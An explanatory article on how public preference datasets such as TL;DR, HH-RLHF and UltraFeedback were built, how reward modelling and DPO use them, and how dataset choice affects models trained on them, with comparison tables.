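# Why public preference datasets differ in quality, and how the differences affect the models trained on them

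## What is a preference dataset, and how does it train a model?

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts for a language model, each with two or more responses and a record of which response a judge preferred. Developers use these datasets late in training. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, then learns to follow instructions from example answers. This second step is called supervised fine-tuning, and it produces an SFT model. Preference training usually comes next and steers the SFT model towards the better of its possible answers. This is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though the feedback now often comes from another language model, and one of the most popular methods does not use reinforcement learning. Some preference datasets are free for anyone to download, and models trained on different ones turn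 out differently.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) noted that technical reports on the best models stress the quality of preference data but give almost no details of it. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Most of the published evidence therefore concerns a handful of public datasets and open models of up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which are small compared with the leading models of 2026.

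*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives an example entry adapted from HH-RLHF, a preference dataset released by Anthropic. A user has heard that garlic is a natural antibiotic and asks whether it helps with colds. One answer reads "It can be helpful against colds, but may make you stink." The other suggests that garlic might be one of the best natural antibiotics and concludes that it would probably help. A person compared the two and chose the first.

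The question is the *prompt* and the two answers are *responses*. The *judge* who compares them may be a paid worker, a crowd of Reddit users casting votes, or a language model. The judge's decision is the *label*, which marks one response as *chosen* and the other as *rejected*. The whole entry is a *preference pair*. It doesn't record the reason for the decision, such as whether the chosen response was more modest, shorter, or funnier.

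As Lambert points out, the chosen response only has to be better than the alternatives shown, and a model can learn from a pair in which both responses are wrong. The label also doesn't record how much better the chosen response is. In another pair from Jurafsky and Martin, the prompt asks what malaria is. The chosen response quotes a health agency's definition, and the rejected one amounts to "I don't know." These responses differ in quality far more than the two garlic answers do, but each pair counts once.

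Many judges supply more than a single choice, and dataset makers then simplify their judgments. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, while a pick of only the best of four yields three. If the judge scores each response, dataset makers commonly take the highest-scoring response as chosen and a random lower-scoring one as rejected, which gives a *binarized* dataset. Even when annotators mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, developers usually reduce it to a binary choice before training.

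### From labels to scores

To learn from pairs, a model needs some assumption about how labels come about. Nearly everybody uses the one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a hidden score, and the probability that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

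Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $r(x,y)$ the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The logistic sigmoid $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability.

Suppose the garlic answer about the smell scores 2.00 and its rival scores 0.61. The gap is 1.39 and $e^{-1.39}$ is about 0.25, so the probability that a judge prefers the first answer is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.80. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, which here are 4 to 1. A gap of zero gives a probability of 0.50, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95.

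Scores of 102.00 and 100.61 would predict the same labels as scores of 2.00 and 0.61, because only the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt matters. Preference pairs therefore can't show whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to a different prompt. The formula also puts all the responses to a prompt on a single scale. If half the judges strongly prefer short answers and half strongly prefer long ones, the gap between a short and a long answer is zero, the same as if no judge cared about length.

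A *reward model* is a model that estimates these scores. Developers usually build it from an existing language model by replacing the last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then train it to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the dataset and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over its pairs. If the reward model scores the chosen response 1.39 higher than the rejected one, the pair's loss is 0.22. If it scores the rejected response 1.39 higher, the loss is 1.61. Each pair's effect on the model's update is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the rejected response being better, which is 0.20 in the first case and 0.80 in the second. Pairs that the model ranks against the label therefore have the strongest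 effect, even when the label is wrong.

If a pair has five labels, four favoring one response and one favoring the other, their effects on training cancel out when the reward model scores the favored response about 1.39 higher. When each pair has only one label, a reward model can learn such proportions only from many similar pairs.

### From scores to a better language model

A reward model scores text and writes none. One way to use it is *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. The language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) followed this route for summaries of Reddit posts: people compared summaries, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and PPO trained the summarizer on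 its scores. In symbols, the aim is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the language model in training gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model it started from, normally the SFT model. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The penalty matters because a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. Without it, the language model could wander off into odd text that happens to get high scores.

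Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The problem above has an exact solution: the best possible language model multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, the same equation gives the score in terms of the language model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

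The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair and drops out of the gap. Put what remains into the reward model's loss and the result is the loss for *direct preference optimization* (DPO):

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma(s_c - s_r)\big], \qquad s_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

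Here $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the scores that the language model's own probabilities imply for the chosen and the rejected response, and the average again runs over the pairs in $D$. The fraction measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a typical value, a gap of 1.39 means that the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have grown about a millionfold. Small changes to each token (a word or piece of a word) can produce this growth, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For two responses of 100 tokens each, it is enough to make every token of the chosen one about 7% more likely and every token of the rejected one about 7% less likely.

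PPO and DPO can start from the same pairs but use them differently. In PPO, the pairs train only the reward model, and the language model then learns from responses it writes itself, called *on-policy* data. In DPO, the language model learns directly from the responses in the dataset. In a public dataset, these are nearly always *off-policy*, meaning another model wrote them. Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO to use responses from the reference model. They had no such model for HH-RLHF, so they first fine-tuned one on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch with the dataset.

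Studies disagree about whether DPO or PPO is better, and the differences they report are small. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarization test, with the language model GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained 13-billion-parameter models on five datasets with both methods, and PPO scored higher by an average of 0.7 points over a broad set of benchmarks.

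### Four ways in which datasets can differ

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe the making of a preference dataset as three draws, one after another. With $x$ for the prompt, $y_A$ and $y_B$ for the responses and $\ell$ for the label, the probability of an entry is

$$\Pr(x)\;\cdot\;\Pr(y_A, y_B \mid x)\;\cdot\;\Pr(\ell \mid x, y_A, y_B)$$

Preference datasets can differ in four ways: their prompts, responses, labels and number of entries. The prompt drawn for the garlic entry was a question about colds, but another dataset might have had a request for computer code. The two responses depended on which response models the makers used and how they sampled from them. A judge then labeled the responses.

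The responses are drawn before the label, so a judge can only choose among the responses on offer. If both responses always share some trait, we can't learn from the labels whether people like it. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its judges express. Changing the models that write the responses also changes the labels, even if the judge stays the same.

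The number of pairs in a preference dataset can overstate its variety. The formula treats pairs as independent, but often they are not. A dataset of 60,000 pairs might come from 60,000 prompts, or from 10,000 prompts with four ranked responses each, which yield six pairs per prompt and much less variety.

Public datasets tend to differ in their prompts, response models, judge and size all at once. If researchers train a model on each of two datasets, they can tell which dataset produced the better model, but not which of these differences was responsible. To isolate one factor, they have to hold the others fixed, for instance by having a second judge label the same responses.

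### Three measures of quality

"Better" has at least three meanings in this literature. The easiest to check is accuracy on held-out pairs. Researchers set aside part of the dataset, train a reward model on the rest, and count how often it gives the chosen response the higher score. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. But the held-out pairs come from the same prompts, response models and judge as the training pairs, so learning the judge's quirks raises a reward model's accuracy. A dataset full of lopsided pairs like the malaria one will also look better than a dataset of close calls. And accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so a gap of 0.01 in the right direction counts as much as a gap of 3.

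An outside test avoids the first two problems, since every reward model is scored on the same pairs. The best known is *RewardBench* (2024), a set of prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Its harder successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), sets one correct response against three wrong ones for most of its 1,865 prompts, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. When Shen and colleagues added training pairs from four datasets, accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, but scores on *RewardBench* often stayed flat and sometimes fell.

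The third measure is to train a language model on the data and test it on benchmarks, since most developers ultimately care about the language model. Ivison and colleagues used 11 benchmarks, covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following, and averaged the results by category. This takes much more computing, and the results depend on the starting model and the training method as well as the data.

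A good score on the outside test is a poor guide to that last measure. Ivison and colleagues trained reward models of two sizes, either on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with labels from GPT-4, or on a mixture of UltraFeedback and five other datasets. They tested each reward model on *RewardBench*, had it pick the best of 16 responses from the SFT model (*best-of-N sampling*), and used it to train a 13-billion-parameter language model with PPO.

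| Reward model and data | Outside test | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 |
| 13 billion parameters, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| 70 billion parameters, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 |
| 70 billion parameters, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 |

The best-of-16 column averages only the benchmarks that require long answers, so it is not comparable with the PPO column. At the smaller size, the mixture raised the outside score by 18.8 points, but the finished language model scored 0.6 points lower. That drop is too small to show harm, but there is no sign of a benefit.

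Malik and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. Across 113 reward models, scores on their test correlated closely with best-of-16 results (0.87, where 1 is perfect). They then ran PPO with 17 reward models on an 8-billion-parameter SFT model called Tulu 3. The weakest reward models gave weak results, but all those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the test gave about the same results, roughly level with DPO on the same preference data. One possible reason, which they take from 2025 work by Noam Razin and colleagues, is that PPO also needs the reward model's scores to vary across the responses of the model being trained. If a reward model ranks those responses correctly but scores them almost alike, PPO has little signal to learn from, and accuracy does not measure this variation.

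Some reward models with top scores did much worse than that. They had started from a different model, Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct, and language models trained on their scores often failed to improve, even though Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train their own reward model with the recipe behind a high-scoring one, instead of using the finished model.

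## How were the main open datasets made?

Three datasets appear often in experiments on open preference data. OpenAI made TL;DR in 2020, Anthropic made HH-RLHF in 2022, and a group based mainly at Tsinghua University made UltraFeedback in 2023. TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts, HH-RLHF contains open-ended chats, and UltraFeedback contains single questions and tasks from six older datasets. People judged the responses in TL;DR and HH-RLHF, while GPT-4 judged those in UltraFeedback. Each name also refers to more than one set of response pairs, so two papers that name the same dataset may have used different data.

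### TL;DR

Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary headed "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). In 2017 Michael Völske and colleagues published a collection of about three million posts with such summaries. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used 123,169 of them, about 4%. It excluded nearly 20,000 exact duplicates, posts longer than 512 tokens, posts on subjects such as suicide, and everything from subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that a general reader might not understand. It then kept only posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long.

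The team set this length rule to limit the effect of length on people's judgments, but the rule covers only the summaries that Reddit users wrote. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt OpenAI's training process from the public data and found summaries of up to 169 tokens in the preference pairs. The median chosen summary has 32 tokens and the median rejected one has 30.

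The filtering left a narrow range of subjects. More than half of the posts come from the subreddit r/relationships, about two thirds concern relationships of some kind, and 0.1% concern cooking.

The summaries came from Reddit users and from OpenAI models of 750 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The team worked in rounds. It first sampled summaries from SFT models, had people compare them, and trained a reward model on the results. It then used the reward model to produce better summaries, either by picking the best of up to 512 samples or through PPO, and had people compare those in the next round. The researchers admit that they had no systematic plan for which models to include. By their count, about 44% of the comparisons were between a Reddit user's summary and a model's, and another 41% were between two samples from the same model.

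OpenAI chose and trained its labelers carefully. It hired them through Upwork, a freelancing site, and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid them by the hour. New labelers first completed a paid training set, and for some comparisons they immediately saw which summary the researchers had picked and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before reading the post, a labeler wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that reading the post first would have hidden. The labeler then read the post and marked a preference on a nine-point scale. The written instructions gave most weight to whether a summary captured the essence of the post and least to whether it matched the post's style. Most comparisons got one label, but 10 to 20% of each labeler's work came from a shared pool so that the researchers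 could check labelers against one another.

The OpenAI paper reports 64,832 comparisons, almost exactly the number of labels used to train its final reward models. The public training split is larger. Huang and colleagues trained on 92,858 pairs, and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a comparison of human and AI feedback, gives the figure as 92,000. OpenAI also released a separate validation split, which includes some summaries of news articles and covers a far wider variety of response models, with 241 pairings of summary sources compared with 47 in the training split. The figure of 179,000 sometimes given for TL;DR is probably the two splits added together, in which case training on all of it leaves no held-out pairs.

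### HH-RLHF

HH stands for "helpful and harmless". In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with an Anthropic model, usually one with 52 billion parameters. The workers wrote whatever they liked instead of using a list of prompts. At each turn they picked one of two responses, and the conversation continued from the one they picked.

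A typical HH-RLHF conversation yields about four comparisons. The prompt in each pair is the whole conversation up to that comparison, so pairs from the same conversation share much of their text.

Workers did one of two tasks. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task, known as red-teaming, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the *more harmful* response. Developers who want a harmless model have to reverse those labels, treating the less harmful response as chosen.

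Bai and colleagues set up red-teaming this way so that workers could push a model as far as possible. As a result, the helpful conversations tend to improve from turn to turn, while the red-teaming conversations tend to get worse. They later concluded that this made it harder to train one model to be both helpful and harmless, and advised others to have workers continue from the better response.

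Anthropic gave its judges much less guidance than OpenAI had, largely letting them decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful. It hoped that a big, varied dataset would be as useful as a small, carefully checked one. Most of the judges were Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and they produced about 80% of the data. Others came from Upwork.

Early in collecting HH-RLHF, Anthropic's researchers found that roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data. They read those workers' conversations and kept working with the ones who wrote well and varied their subjects. They guessed that good writers would also be good judges, and did not select workers by the quality of their labels. So a large part of HH-RLHF may reflect the tastes of quite a small group. Anthropic told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check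 facts, and the workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work.

Workers also marked how strongly they preferred one response to the other. Bai and colleagues dropped the pairs with the weakest preferences, so HH-RLHF contains fewer close comparisons than the workers saw. They gave the remaining pairs equal weight.

The data came in three batches, each from better models than the last:

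- The base batch has 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. The responses came from a model that Anthropic had trained to behave as if its prompt contained example chats with a good assistant.
- For the next batch, the same kind of model wrote several responses at a time, most often 16, and a reward model trained on the base batch selected among them. This added 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and only 2,000 red-teaming ones.
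- The last batch used models that had already gone through reinforcement learning, with new versions roughly every week for five weeks. It has 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no red-teaming.

The dataset contains about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons. Nearly all the red-teaming pairs contain responses from the earliest and weakest model, while most of the helpfulness pairs contain responses from improved models.

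Papers that use "the Anthropic data" often use different parts of it. The UltraFeedback team counted 118,263 pairs in "Anthropic Helpful", which matches the number of helpfulness comparisons in all three batches. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* reports just over 40,000 training pairs each for the helpful and harmless tasks, and the helpful count fits the base batch alone. Ivison and colleagues trained on 158,530 pairs, which must include both tasks.

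### UltraFeedback

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, wanted a preference dataset that was both large and varied, and thought that human judges were too slow and expensive to supply one. They wrote no new prompts. They took 63,967 from six existing datasets, and Ivison and colleagues' later breakdown shows how many came from each:

| Source | Prompts | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
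| FLAN | 20,939 | Standard language-processing tasks |
| ShareGPT | 19,948 | Conversations with ChatGPT that users posted online |
| Evol-Instruct | 10,000 | Instructions that a language model rewrote to make them harder |
| UltraChat | 9,929 | Conversations generated by language models |
| FalseQA | 2,339 | Questions that rest on a false premise |
| TruthfulQA | 811 | Questions that tempt a model to repeat a popular misconception |

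Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, responded to each prompt. The pool ranged from GPT-4, ChatGPT and Google's Bard to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. Cui and colleagues included several sizes of the same model, such as Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so that the same style would appear in both good and bad responses. If every good response had been in GPT-4's style, a reward model could have learned to recognize that style instead of quality.

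To get more variety, the researchers also gave each model a short principle to follow, such as one about honesty or helpfulness. They wrote one principle for each quality they cared about and had GPT-4 write ten more.

GPT-4 then judged the responses in two separate ways. In one, it saw all four responses to a prompt together and scored each from 1 to 5 on four aspects:

- instruction following
- truthfulness, which means agreement with the facts and with the prompt
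- honesty, which means admitting uncertainty where there is some
- helpfulness

In one type of annotation, the researchers gave GPT-4 a written standard for every score and required it to explain its reasons. In the other, GPT-4 saw one response at a time, wrote a critique as a tutor might, and gave the response an overall score out of 10.

Published sizes for UltraFeedback range from 61,000 to more than a million, depending on what is counted. The dataset has about 64,000 prompts and 255,864 responses, four per prompt. Each response has four aspect scores, which makes just over a million scores and explains the claim of a "million-scale" dataset. Four responses allow six pairs per prompt, or about 384,000 pairs in total. Cui and colleagues count 340,025, and the missing 44,000 or so are presumably ties, which have no chosen response. The figure of 61,000 comes from the binarized versions,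 which keep one pair per prompt and leave out some prompts that their makers removed or held back for testing. A model trained on a binarized version is therefore trained on fewer than a fifth of the available pairs.

UltraFeedback contains only single-turn prompts, and the researchers did not try to include prompts about safety. Its responses average 305 tokens, compared with 95 in the helpful part of HH-RLHF and 37 in TL;DR.

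### The versions of UltraFeedback

To binarize UltraFeedback, a developer has to choose the best of four responses, and can use either GPT-4's overall score or the average of its four aspect scores. The two methods don't always pick the same response. Suppose one response scores 5, 5, 5 and 3 on the four aspects and another scores 4, 4, 4 and 5, with helpfulness listed last. The averages are 4.50 and 4.25, so averaging selects the less helpful response. As *Helpful or Safe?* points out, a single verdict per prompt has to settle every such conflict, and the finished pair does not show that there was one.

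The two scores also differ because GPT-4 saw all four responses together when it gave the aspect scores, but only one response at a time when it gave the overall scores. Cui and colleagues suggest that seeing the responses side by side made the aspect scores more consistent. If a model trained on the averaged version does better, the cause could be the four aspects, the side-by-side view, or both.

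Some of the overall scores were also plainly wrong. The team that trained Zephyr, a well-known open chat model, used a version of the dataset that relied on these scores to sort responses into chosen and rejected. In late 2023 Argilla, a company that makes data-labeling software, checked the highest-scoring chosen responses and found many bad ones that had the maximum score of 10 despite highly negative critiques from GPT-4. Argilla identified hundreds of these cases at first, then about 2,000, and reported the problem to the UltraFeedback team.

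The makers later explained on the dataset's web page that 2,628 responses had a score of 10 and that many of them should have scored 1. Such errors damage preference training because binarization takes the highest-scoring response as chosen, so a false 10 nearly always puts one of the worst responses in place of the best.

Argilla published its own binarized version of UltraFeedback, which avoids the false overall scores by using the average of the aspect scores instead. The UltraFeedback team later repaired the overall scores by changing a 10 to a 1 where the aspect scores were very low, keeping the 10 where they were high, and having the cases in between scored again. Copies of the earlier data still have the false scores.

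Argilla's later, cleaned release of UltraFeedback fixed a different problem. Cui and colleagues had included every question from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that consists only of test questions, partly because its reference answers make honesty easier to judge. A model trained on the original dataset has therefore already seen the test questions, along with better and worse answers to them. If it scores well on TruthfulQA, we can't tell how much of the score reflects greater truthfulness.

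The researchers checked for overlap with three other tests by searching for shared runs of 13 words. They removed 48 overlapping prompts and advised others to check any further benchmarks themselves. Argilla's cleaned release leaves out the TruthfulQA prompts. Ivison and colleagues used two versions of this release, one with overall scores and one with averaged aspect scores, each containing 60,908 pairs.

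### Other open datasets

Some datasets infer preferences from votes that people cast for other reasons. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) pairs two comments on the same Reddit post and takes the one with more votes as chosen. Early comments collect more votes simply because more people see them, so SHP uses a pair only if the chosen comment was not the earlier one. Its successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds questions and answers from the Stack Exchange websites and has several million pairs.

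Researchers rarely use all of SHP. Cui and colleagues kept only pairs in which one comment had more than twice the other's votes, with at most five pairs per post, which left 198,556 pairs. Ivison and colleagues drew 500,000 pairs at random from SHP-2.

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Its operators have released several sets of votes. Ivison and colleagues used one from 2023 and one from 2024. They left out ties. They also left out conversations of more than one turn, because the two conversations diverge after the first response but the visitor casts only one vote on the whole. That left 20,465 pairs from the 2023 set and 34,269 from the 2024 set.

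Nectar, from the University of California, Berkeley, also uses GPT-4 as the judge, but GPT-4 ranked seven responses per prompt, whereas for UltraFeedback it scored four. Seven responses form 21 pairs, so Nectar's roughly 183,000 prompts yield 3.8 million pairs. Ivison and colleagues' version has 180,099 pairs, about one per prompt.

NVIDIA went back to human judges for HelpSteer and its successors. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the paper on the latest of them, describes improving the labels through detailed guidelines with examples, a training course that annotators must pass, and manual review of their work. Human labels also made it easier for NVIDIA to release HelpSteer under a license that allows commercial use. UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Nectar are in English only, while HelpSteer3 includes some other languages.

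PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, focuses on harmful requests. It has separate labels for which response is more helpful and which is safer, so developers can use either judgment on its own.

Two datasets from 2024 draw heavily on earlier ones. Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K consists of pairs selected from several earlier datasets, including HelpSteer2. The preference mixture for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, combines old and new prompts. It follows UltraFeedback's method, but newer models, including Tülu 3 itself, generate the responses and GPT-4o judges them.

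| Dataset | Date | Prompts | Who wrote the responses | Judge | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 2020 | Reddit posts to summarize | OpenAI models, Reddit users | Trained, paid labelers | 92,858 for training |
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | Crowdworkers' chats | Anthropic models | The same crowdworkers | About 160,000 |
| SHP; SHP-2 | 2023 | Reddit posts; SHP-2 adds Stack Exchange | Users of those sites | Users' votes | 385,000; 4.8 million |
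| Chatbot Arena | 2023, 2024 | Visitors' own questions | Dozens of chatbots | The same visitors | 33,000 and 55,000 votes, including ties |
| UltraFeedback | 2023 | Six older datasets | 17 models | GPT-4 | 340,025, or about 61,000 binarized |
| Nectar | 2023 | Older datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, smaller open models | GPT-4 | 3.8 million, or about 180,000 with one per prompt |
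| HelpSteer | 2023 | Tasks such as rewriting and summarizing | An NVIDIA model | Paid annotators | 9,270 binarized |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 2023–2024 | Mostly harmful requests | Models from the Llama family | People with AI help | About 167,000 |
| HelpSteer2 | 2024 | Mostly ShareGPT | Mostly NVIDIA models | Paid annotators | About 10,000 |
| Skywork-80K | 2024 | Older datasets | Mixed | Mixed | 80,000, later 77,000 |
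| Tülu 3 mixture | 2024 | Older datasets and new prompts | Many models, including Tülu 3 | Mostly GPT-4o | About 270,000 for the 8-billion-parameter model |
| HelpSteer3 | 2025 | General, science, code, several languages | Open models from several companies | Paid annotators, including specialists | About 40,000 |

The datasets in the table overlap. UltraFeedback, Nectar and HelpSteer2 all include ShareGPT conversations, and Nectar also includes prompts from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. A developer who combines several of these datasets therefore gets fewer distinct prompts than their combined total.

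A dataset built from older ones can also inherit their errors and test questions. The first version of the Skywork selection included about 5,000 pairs whose prompts overlapped with *RewardBench*, the test Skywork used to show how good its reward models were. Those pairs came from one of the older datasets, and the second version, with 77,000 pairs, leaves them out.

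## How much does the choice of dataset change the trained model?

Two research groups have measured the dataset's effect by training copies of the same model on different datasets with the same settings. In the comparison with the most datasets, the best one raised the model's average benchmark score by 4.2 points and the worst lowered it by 5.3. A later comparison on eight newer models found smaller gaps, but again one dataset performed best. Neither comparison included the TL;DR dataset, which covers only summarization.

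### Fourteen datasets on one model

Ivison and colleagues ran their comparison in 2024, with models that are now old. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model that the Allen Institute for AI had built on Meta's Llama 2, and used DPO to train a fresh copy on each dataset for three passes through the data. They had picked the other settings in trial runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, which may have given those two datasets a slight advantage.

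The count of fourteen includes UltraFeedback twice, once with overall scores and once with aspect scores, so there are thirteen different datasets. StackExchange consists of paired answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. PRM800k is a set of mathematics solutions from OpenAI, from which the researchers paired a correct solution with an incorrect one. AlpacaFarm has two versions, one labeled by people and one by GPT-4. Capybara and Orca Pairs are small datasets of model-written responses.

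The table shows three of the six categories of benchmark. The average covers all six and weights them equally.

| Training data | Pairs | Truthfulness | Instruction following | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the SFT model) | – | 56.6 | 44.2 | 91.8 | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback, averaged aspect scores | 60,908 | 69.3 | 52.8 | 91.9 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall scores | 60,908 | 67.6 | 51.1 | 92.1 | 60.3 |
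| Nectar | 180,099 | 68.2 | 47.8 | 93.1 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 65.6 | 45.4 | 93.1 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 60.3 | 45.2 | 92.5 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | 500,000 | 67.4 | 44.6 | 92.6 | 57.8 |
| Capybara | 7,563 | 57.5 | 46.1 | 91.5 | 57.2 |
| Orca Pairs | 12,859 | 57.9 | 46.2 | 90.5 | 57.2 |
| SHP-2 | 500,000 | 62.2 | 45.6 | 90.4 | 56.9 |
| PRM800k | 6,949 | 54.7 | 43.4 | 91.9 | 56.9 |
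| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | 19,465 | 57.7 | 46.3 | 89.5 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | 9,686 | 56.1 | 44.5 | 90.7 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 20,465 | 58.5 | 50.8 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | 34,269 | 56.7 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 51.5 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 9.5 points. For comparison, Ivison and colleagues ran the same tests on three well-known chat models from other developers, all built on the same 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Those models scored between 51.3 and 57.7, a range of 6.4 points.

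Most of the datasets changed the average much less than UltraFeedback did. Five of them, including SHP-2 with its 500,000 pairs, changed it by half a point or less. Differences that small may be chance, since the table has only one run per dataset. A repeat of the PPO run on UltraFeedback with the same setup averaged 61.7 instead of 62.2. One repeat is weak evidence, but if DPO runs vary about as much, HH-RLHF, HelpSteer and StackExchange are tied. UltraFeedback's lead of 2.9 points over HH-RLHF is much harder to attribute to chance.

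Training on preference data hardly changed the models' factual knowledge. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, every trained model scored between 54.7 and 55.7, compared with 55.4 for the SFT model. The researchers concluded that public preference data mainly improves chat abilities and style and is much less useful for teaching new facts.

The biggest gains were in truthfulness and instruction following, and both need careful interpretation. TruthfulQA is the only benchmark in the truthfulness category, so it makes up a sixth of the average. It accounts for 2.1 points of UltraFeedback's 4.2-point gain, and instruction following accounts for another 1.4. The UltraFeedback runs used Argilla's cleaned release, so they did not train directly on the test questions, but Nectar, which takes prompts from the original UltraFeedback, may include some of them.

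Two of the three instruction-following benchmarks, AlpacaEval 1 and 2, have GPT-4 compare the model's answers with those of another model. GPT-4 also labeled UltraFeedback and Nectar, so a model trained on either has learned the preferences of the judge that later scores it. Ivison and colleagues suspected this effect in their PPO runs, where optimizing harder for the reward model's scores kept improving AlpacaEval 2 results while mathematics results got worse. The shared judge can't fully explain the instruction-following scores, because models trained on the two Chatbot Arena datasets, which human visitors labeled, scored within half a point of those trained on the overall-score version of UltraFeedback.

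Chatbot Arena is last in the table only because of its safety scores. The safety category combines a test of whether the model can be prompted to produce hateful text with one that checks whether it refuses dangerous requests and still answers harmless ones that look similar. On the average of the other five categories, the 2023 Arena data moves from thirteenth place to fourth, with 52.2 against 49.8 for the SFT model, and even the 2024 data scores slightly above that baseline. The researchers suspected that Arena visitors tend to prefer more toxic answers. A developer who handles safety in some other way might reasonably rank these datasets quite differently.

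### The same ranking with PPO

The datasets in the table range from about 7,000 to 500,000 pairs, and all the models in it were trained with DPO. To test whether the ranking depended on dataset size or training method, Ivison and colleagues took five of the datasets, cut the larger ones to the size of UltraFeedback, and trained models on each with both DPO and PPO. Each PPO run used prompts from the same dataset as its reward model.

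| Training data | Pairs | DPO average | PPO average |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, averaged aspect scores | 60,908 | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| Nectar | 60,908 | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 60,908 | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| StackExchange | 60,908 | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 20,465 | 54.7 | 55.9 |

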